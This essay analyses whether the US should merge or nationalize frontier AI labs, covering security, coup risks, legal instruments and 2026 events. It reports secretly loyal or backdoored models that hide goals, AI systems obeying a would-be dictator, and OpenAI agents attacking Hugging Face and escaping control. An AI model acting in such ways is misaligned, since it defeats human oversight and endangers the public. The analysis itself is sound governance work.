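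A single project could help or hurt the US in its race with China. Pooling chips would speed up American work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might respond by merging its own companies, perhaps more efficiently than the US, or by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created a project to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead. This is the most damaging objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, which relies on the government being willing to pause.

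China would almost certainly notice the project, as Katzke and Futerman also expect. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spoke to people ranging from intelligence officers to hardware engineers, who all agreed that the project would use too much energy to hide. The Harrises doubt that this matters much, since they think China could hardly push harder than it already does. But China has no known national AGI programme, so it still has a lot of room to speed up.

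A merger could also happen without a government decision if training became so expensive that only one company could afford it. Forethought doubts that costs alone would have this effect. Suppose training AGI costs $200 billion and sales bring in $500 billion. Two companies that split the sales equally could each pay for their own training and have $50 billion left, so a second company would have a reason to enter the market.

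More likely, one company would automate its research first and leave the others behind. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading company to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Aschenbrenner describes, rivals would be at most about a year behind. The sales would also put powerful models on more companies' servers, where spies could steal them.

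### Security at the companies and data centres

The Harrises spent twelve months on *America's Superintelligence Project* and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and executives, former intelligence officers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who assessed it as attackers would. The group concluded that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable the $2 billion site, and its security chief expected repairs to take six months to a year. Simple, cheap additions to the site would stop the least expensive versions of the attack.

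Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Chinese factories make many of the transformers and other components that data centres need, and an intelligence service could tamper with them before delivery. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers. These chips run even when the server is off and have privileged access to it, so whoever controls them can attack the server from inside.

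The AI companies were also vulnerable. A former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises about two security flaws that together would have let somebody copy the weights of the company's most valuable model without detection. He said staff had reported both, but the company had left them open for months. Researchers also said that an expert would need only ten minutes to explain some ideas that would make training ten times more efficient. Strict vetting might prevent such leaks, but the project could lose many of its best people because, by a senior colleague's estimate, well over half of the researchers at one leading company were born abroad.

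Most of the Harrises' sources are anonymous and the public version of the study redacts long passages, so outsiders cannot check much of what it reports. Its findings are consistent with Aschenbrenner's low opinion of the companies' security, but few of them are reasons for a merger. The Harrises recommend that the NSA help all the leading companies, and they say many of their proposed measures could begin without a national project.

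A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to do it. Forethought expects it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than all the companies combined, it would have more employees and buildings for spies to target. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the means to attack a well-guarded project and would have a stronger motive.

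Putting everything in one secure data centre would also expose the project to sabotage, according to the Harrises. If saboteurs destroyed the centre, the project would have to stop or move to a less secure site, where its weights would be easier to steal. Spreading the work over several sites would reduce that danger, but intelligence specialists told the Harrises that the links between sites would be too vulnerable.

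### Presidents, executives and the people who can refuse

Aschenbrenner would rather trust the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders than a company's board. Rebecca Gibbons supports part of this in a September 2026 War on the Rocks article comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A President can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the President, Congress can impeach him, the 25th Amendment provides a way to remove him, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. Company heads answer to investors, and Gibbons wants institutional limits on their decisions, with oversight and regulation for every developer.

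If a single company had superintelligence, Aschenbrenner would have a strong case for preferring the state. But his comparison between a President and a chief executive leaves out the most relevant case, in which there is no merger and the President faces several companies with similar systems. The government can then prosecute an executive who abuses his power, and the companies can refuse to help a President who does the same. A merger would give the same people control of both the government's powers and the companies' systems.

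*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why this could be so dangerous. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that could do these people's jobs might obey one person without question.

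Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion such systems in 2030. They divide the computing power they expect the company to have, about 10²³ operations a second, by estimates for a human brain, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The result is rough because that range is so wide, and it assumes AI as efficient as a brain, but even a million systems would be a large workforce under one person's command.

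A leader could also make AI systems secretly loyal to him. He would tell his AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually the military would buy systems that contained it. Researchers have shown on a small scale that a model can hide its real goal until it has a chance to act. Finally, a leader who kept the best models for himself would have better advice than his opponents on strategy, propaganda and gaps in the constitution.

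Davidson and colleagues think the risk would be serious with several companies but much higher with a single project. Rivals would have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty and a reason to expose it. This protection is limited because companies do not normally let competitors examine the models they keep for internal use, though outsiders can still notice what those models do. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The victim of an attack by a secret government project might find it harder to make the attack public.

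Aschenbrenner relies partly on officers refusing illegal orders, but this is the easiest of his checks to lose, since automating the armed forces removes those officers. Davidson and colleagues want governments to require AI systems to follow the law. A system that did so reliably might refuse illegal orders more often than a frightened officer would. However, one change to a model could alter the behaviour of every copy, whereas thousands of officers each decide for themselves. Davidson and colleagues therefore want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person to direct enough military systems to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers would be hard if the government had merged them all.

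Courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI could replace those officials. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do this, and he returned the mills. The ruling worked because Truman and his officials obeyed it. A President whose agencies ran on AI loyal to him would have less need to obey such a ruling, and if the project was secret, few people would know enough to bring a case.

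Congress could still refuse to pay for the project. The Harrises want to weaken that power by providing money that does not expire at the end of the year, because annual budget disputes could freeze the project. They acknowledge that Congress would give up some control. Removing a President is harder than cutting his budget, because conviction after impeachment takes two-thirds of the Senate, and the 25th Amendment relies on the Vice President and a Cabinet that the President chose. Even a successful removal takes effect only if the armed forces obey the successor.

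Courts and Congress, like the officers' check, therefore depend on people with practical power obeying the law when the President does not. American institutions have lasted for more than two centuries with people in those posts, which is poor evidence of how they would hold up with machines there. For the old checks to keep working, somebody would have to decide before deployment whose orders the AI systems follow, who can change this and who can inspect the systems. A President could try to undo these rules, but he would have to do it openly or persuade other people to help.

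The nuclear comparison also fails on "surety", the Pentagon's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Gibbons explains that governments guard their nuclear weapons closely, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely and quickly as possible. A merged project could stop selling its best models. That would solve part of the problem, but it would give the government an even greater advantage over everyone else, and AI agents could still escape by themselves, as OpenAI's did. The Harrises also note that the officers in charge of a nuclear weapon decide little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while a user can ask an AI system for almost anything, so launch codes are a poor model for controlling it.

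### What one project would need

Barnett and Scher list seven ways a national project could fail. To succeed, it would have to stay ahead of China, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid a war and overcome any limits of chips or current methods. It would also have to build systems that did what people intended, turn them into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab. Failing at any one of these would defeat its aims. Even if each step had a 90% chance of success, the whole plan would work only about 48% of the time, assuming the steps were independent. They are not fully independent, because a long lead would help with several of them.

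Barnett and Scher also compare the risks of different arrangements. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International ability to halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Harmful lock-in means a bad outcome that lasts, such as a stable global dictatorship. By these ratings, a national project's only advantage over lightly regulated companies is that it reduces misuse, and it makes war and lock-in more likely. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, while Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. Both pairs have doubts about a merger, so those doubts do not depend on one view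 of alignment. But the table omits the most serious alternative, which is several companies under strict security and regulation.

The Harrises are more favourable to a national project, though they don't want officials to run it day to day. The government people they interviewed mostly agreed that the government would run it badly. They suggest the Department of Energy as the most likely overseer, with private companies doing the work and investors getting a share of the profits. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would all have to approve major decisions. The overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems, and nobody would use a highly persuasive model on their own.

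These rules are sensible for preventing accidents and individual misconduct, but they are less complete on abuse by the people at the top. *America's Superintelligence Project* leaves open how many people should have to approve a major decision, how to verify that the chain of command is sound, and how to keep its leaders accountable to voters. The Harrises warn that a political appointee in charge of superintelligence might have more power than any leader in history, so these questions most need answers.

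Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which takes no position on whether to merge the companies. Her seven features are:

1. **Reporting.** Technical teams tell leaders about dangerous capabilities at set times and in emergencies, and staff can object without fear of retaliation.
2. **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run for a short time, and teams must make a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence, before they continue.
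3. **A board.** Civilian experts with legal authority from Congress approve or block large training runs and important internal uses of models.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the probability of catastrophe.
5. **A geopolitics division.** A separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for crises such as theft, threats of war or an internal coup.
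6. **Verification.** A national laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty on AI.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board limits how much authority AI researchers have and how far they may speed up the work, and safety teams decide in advance what to use them for.

Some of these have good precedents. Any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. The emergency reports have a model in the American government's system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

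Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the features would slow the project. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for a system far more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause. A government that had merged the companies to win a race would be under pressure to overrule the board, so the board would need to get its authority from Congress.

The features do much less to limit concentrated power, which Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves out of scope. The board would judge whether a system was technically safe, not how the President used it, so a superintelligence that followed orders perfectly could pass every safety test and still help the President stay in office illegally.

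Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Or the companies could remain separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The second option keeps more independent developers while giving the government a way to stop a dangerous training run. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a third possibility, in which several governments develop AGI together. Foreign partners might then be able to stop one President from taking sole control.

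The first two options both depend heavily on how competent the American government is. Officials who could not regulate several companies well would probably run one project badly too, and their mistakes would be harder to undo once no independent company could take over the work.

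## What the US government has done since 2024

Since 2024 the US government has left the leading AI companies separate, but it has bought their models, delayed some releases, excluded one company from military work and persuaded six to sign a voluntary accord. Convergence Analysis, where Katzke works, predicted something like this in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. Its paper *Soft Nationalization* predicted that officials would tighten their control step by step as national security worries grew, and take ownership only as a last resort.

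### Means of control short of ownership

The researchers list thirteen sets of measures, each ranging from mild to severe. Limits on development, for example, start with a duty to report large training runs and end with a ban on them. The researchers think officials will choose the least intrusive combination that satisfies them, because a full takeover would face huge resistance and could destroy the competition that put American companies ahead. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024 and had built their long-term plans around AI, so the government could not easily take over their AI laboratories without taking over the rest of each company.

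*Soft Nationalization* leaves the legal limits to later work. Under existing American law, the main instruments look roughly like this:

| Instrument | What the government can compel | Where the law stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Whatever the company agrees to in return for payment, including security measures and terms of use | The company can refuse, and officials may not punish it for its opinions |
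| Security rules | Vetting, secure networks and incident reports from contractors; export licences for sensitive technology | Most of these duties come with a contract, so Congress would have to extend them to other companies |
| Licensing | Official approval before a company trains or releases a model | Congress would have to create the licence, and a very harsh one could count as taking property |
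| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, allocation of scarce goods, information about an industry | The government must pay, and a supplier may refuse to sell what it does not supply |
| Equity stakes | Votes, board seats or vetoes, depending on the shares | The owners must agree, or the government must compensate them |

AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how the law treats secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapon design secret from the moment someone thinks of it, whoever they are, and no equivalent law covers AI. The President can classify information that the government owns or controls, but a private company's training methods usually fall outside that power. Moving researchers to a secure site, as Aschenbrenner expects, would require the companies' agreement or a new law.

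A strict licence could lead to lawsuits even if Congress approved it. According to *The Nationalization of AI Labs*, courts would weigh the economic harm, the owners' reasonable expectations when they invested, and the character of the government's action. A cap on computing power or an order to share models might therefore entitle a company to compensation, which would make the rule expensive but not necessarily stop it.

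The Defense Production Act is the strongest power the government already has. It lets the President give priority to defence orders and decide how companies distribute scarce materials, services and facilities. To control a civilian market this way, he must first find that the item is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot reasonably meet its needs otherwise. The Act also lets officials demand information, a power President Biden used in 2023 to make AI developers report their largest training runs.

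The Defense Production Act does not let the government take over a company. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. A supplier can also reject a priority order if it does not supply the item requested or if the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale. The government could probably get priority access to an existing model or to space in a data centre. It is much less clear that it could make a company retrain a model without safeguards, since the company could reply that it sells no such product.

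jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, notes that governments have recently used the Act for medical supplies and strategic minerals, usually by making it profitable for companies to supply what officials wanted. AI companies now control land, power plants and computers on an industrial scale, so the Act fits them better than it would fit an ordinary software firm. It fits their data centres better than their models' behaviour, though.

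One part of the Act could help with safety by giving companies some protection from competition law when they make voluntary agreements for national defence under government supervision. The Act might therefore allow the joint slowdown that Amodei wants without new legislation, but only if a President were willing to call slower development a defence need.

The government has recent precedents for taking equity in companies. In 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. It also obtained a "golden share" in US Steel. A golden share can give more control than a much larger ordinary stake, and this one lets the President veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters.

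One reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that the term covered too much, since most industries are heavily regulated and nobody calls them nationalized. Another, replying on the forum LessWrong, thought the legal and economic obstacles to a government takeover would not matter if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence. The researchers answered that a government could control weapons, hacking and exports without owning anything. They also expected government involvement to grow over two to five years, with officials trying milder measures first.

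### The Genesis Mission

American officials were using the Manhattan Project's name before they had a programme for it. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which began as a Manhattan Project site, that the US was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and had to win. His remark did not create a programme or impose any duties on AI companies.

On 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, the closest the US government has come to leading an AGI project. He compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. He told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one system, and to use it to speed up research in fields such as nuclear energy, materials and biotechnology. An executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot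 appropriate money. AI companies take part by agreement.

The Harrises had suggested the Department of Energy as the most likely overseer of a national AGI project, and Genesis gives it practice working with AI companies under security rules. But the purpose of Genesis is to apply AI to science, and the order does not set AGI as a goal. The department does not pool the companies' chips or take charge of their models. A later President could build on Genesis to start Aschenbrenner's Project.

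### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the government put much more pressure on a company, Anthropic, to remove restrictions on AI. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited them from using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

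According to Claw Times, a minor outlet summarising an article in The Atlantic, Hegseth also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, suggesting that it would let him make Anthropic hand over its technology on the government's terms. Instead, on 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The threat implies that the armed forces need Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a determination implying that they cannot safely use it.

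The designation lets the department exclude Claude and stops contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not give officials the model or let them change it.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and two courts reached opposite results. The first law covers military procurement and applies only if the supplier has a bad motive. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had acted unlawfully. She found "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

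The second is a 2018 law on supply chain security. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under this law. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. The evidence the majority accepted included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths.

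ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress meant "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" to count as a supply chain risk. Her objection is serious because every careful AI company builds limits into its models, and on the majority's reading, a Defense Secretary could probably exclude any such company.

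On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

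Aschenbrenner's preference for elected governments over chief executives supports Hegseth's side of this dispute. But Aschenbrenner also expected the government to be more careful than the companies, and here Anthropic wanted the limits. Anthropic could refuse because it was independent and had other customers. A merger would remove that check on a President, though the check was weak because officials were free to buy from companies that accepted their terms.

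### The accord, the Force and public shares

Officials demanded much less of the companies on safety. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal teams, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee those teams. The accord is not legally binding, though Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

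Officials met the companies in December to discuss how to carry out the accord. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of the year. The committee is to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether the companies are keeping their promises. Convergence Analysis's levers also include audits and monitoring, but as legal requirements. Under the accord, the companies hire their own auditors, who may be lenient to avoid losing a client.

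On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* lists the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and have 120 days, until February 2027, to assess the risks and recommend a role for the government.

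The Super Intelligence Force relies on coordination. Its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, covers ways to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents "under existing authorities". When the Force began work in October, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A task force cannot create a legal duty to report by issuing a warning, so it would need some other law to punish a company that did not report.

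An intelligence chief running AI policy looks like the national security state getting involved, as Aschenbrenner predicted. Clayton shares part of Aschenbrenner's reasoning, telling the Journal that being first would better enable the US to address the risks. But he did not say that the US should slow down once it was ahead, which is how a lead would improve safety in Aschenbrenner's argument.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate investigations, set priorities for prosecuting misuse by foreign states and criminals, and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". This fits Trump's view that law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. However, prosecutors usually act after the harm is done, and if an AI agent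 escapes on its own, there may be nobody who intended a crime.

The administration has also considered owning part of the industry. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed Public Wealth Fund to which OpenAI would donate shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic stayed out. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in July that Altman was suggesting 5% from each leading company.

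A 5% stake is below the range that *Soft Nationalization* gives for a minority holding, which starts at 10%. Without special voting rights, it would give the public a share of the profits but almost no say over safety. It could also make officials reluctant to impose rules that would lower the value of the government's shares.

In November the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen AI "national champions" and help them expand abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify this, according to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*. Anthropic was reportedly on the list, although the Pentagon calls the company a risk.

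### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner's political proposals have fared worse than his technical forecasts. Dubach found that by May 2026, most of what Aschenbrenner wanted from governments had not happened, or the opposite had happened. The situation was similar in December.

| What he expected | By when | What had happened by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings big technology companies over $100 billion a year | 2025–2026 | Nvidia alone passed this with its data centre products | Met |
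| Models beat people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025–2026 | Models outscore PhD holders on hard science questions | Met, on tests |
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks by itself | Before the Project | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Met |
| A sombre mood in Washington | 2026–2027 | Alarm in both parties in Congress, but not from the President | Partly met |
| The government in charge of AGI development | 2027–2028 | Contracts, delayed releases, an accord and a task force | Partly met |
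| Leading companies merge "voluntarily" | Late 2026–2028 | No merger | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Late 2026–2028 | No such money; private investors pay | Not yet due |
| Core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026–2028 | No public sign of one | Not yet due |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering and office work | 2027–2028 | Under way in software | Not yet due |
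| Intelligence explosion, then superintelligence | 2028–2030 | Neither | Not yet due |

Whether the revenue forecast was met depends on which revenue is counted. Nvidia's data centre sales came to about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, but those sales were of equipment, much of it to other technology companies. Among companies that sell AI models, Reuters put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, citing one source, and Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September. Together these would exceed $100 billion, though annualised figures are extrapolated from a recent month or quarter and can overstate revenue for a full year.

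None of the political forecasts has failed yet, because the deadlines run to 2028, but events so far are evidence against one step in his argument. He expected frightening events to push officials into taking control, as Covid pushed them into lockdowns. Such an event occurred in July 2026, but within three months it had led only to a voluntary accord and a committee. Members of Congress were alarmed, but Trump cited the race with China as a reason not to slow the companies down.

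His other precedent allows more time. About 28 months passed between Einstein's letter and the full-scale effort to build the bomb. If the Hugging Face attack was as important a warning as that letter, the same interval would end in November 2028, just inside his window. Another attack, particularly on a hospital or power grid, could shorten the interval.

Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to test because Situational Awareness allows for defence contracts as well as outright nationalisation, so he could claim success almost whatever happens. Convergence Analysis acknowledges this flexibility in a note, but points out that most of his argument concerns a centralised project. A fair test would be whether, by the end of 2028, the government decides when the leading companies train their most capable models and guards the weights itself. In 2026 it did not routinely do either.

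On 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, and to propose an official definition, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. This could further confuse the scoring, because if the definition covers today's models, officials will be able to announce that the US has superintelligence years before 2030 without any change in the technology.

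Convergence Analysis's predictions have so far been more accurate than Aschenbrenner's. Its researchers expected the US to put gradual pressure on private companies, and not to slow AI development without an agreement that included China. They were less accurate about the purpose of the pressure. In their examples, officials restrict AI because a danger has appeared, but the strongest measure of 2026 punished a company for restrictions it had set itself.

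### Who wants nationalization, and who fears it

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought nationalization into public debate. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* notes that the subject had previously been confined mostly to AI safety circles and classified policy discussions. Participants in the debate now have quite different fears.

Altman came closest to Aschenbrenner's position. According to Futurism, he said in March 2026 that he had long thought it might be better if AGI "were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory. The journalist Casey Newton did not think Altman wanted a government takeover, at least not then. Altman's later offer of 5% is consistent with Newton's view, since it would give the public a share of the profits but leave the companies in charge.

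Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned a technology conference that the government would nationalize Silicon Valley's technology if the industry took everyone's white-collar jobs and also refused to help the military. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so Karp has an interest in other companies cooperating with them. His political point doesn't depend on that interest, because a company that puts voters out of work and turns away the Pentagon would have few defenders in either party.

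Futurism reports that Newton's co-host Kevin Roose saw the Anthropic dispute as a possible "early dress rehearsal" for nationalization. The description is a little strong, because Hegseth ended up refusing Anthropic's product, which is nearly the opposite of seizing it. It fits the threat to use the Defense Production Act much better.

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser and still advises him, ruled out a federal bailout for AI in November 2025. His reason was that the US had at least five major companies building frontier models, and others would replace any that failed. He was talking about bankruptcy, not state control, but anyone who thinks the country is safer because no single AI company is indispensable has a good reason to oppose merging the companies.

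The journalist Spencer Ackerman argued from the left that the government should seize the AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he described AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Some readers thought he wanted to bail out the owners, so he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing.

He fears for people's jobs, freedom and possibly their lives. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and says it is nihilistic to keep building something one believes could do that. He also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

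In securitization terms, Ackerman's referent object is the public, and the threat is the companies' owners. Aschenbrenner and the Commission want the government to beat China, whereas Ackerman wants it to take power back from a few rich Americans, which he calls a question of sovereignty. His argument would therefore still hold if China dropped out of the race, but theirs would be much weaker.

The legal route is the weakest part of his proposal. He would use the Defense Production Act, but the Act doesn't authorize confiscation, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Congress could buy the companies, as France did at great expense when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. At 2026 prices, that would cost trillions of dollars, and most of the money would go to the owners he wants to leave with nothing.

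If Trump had taken Anthropic into public ownership in 2026, he could have given Hegseth control of Claude. Hegseth had spent the year fighting limits on its use for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.
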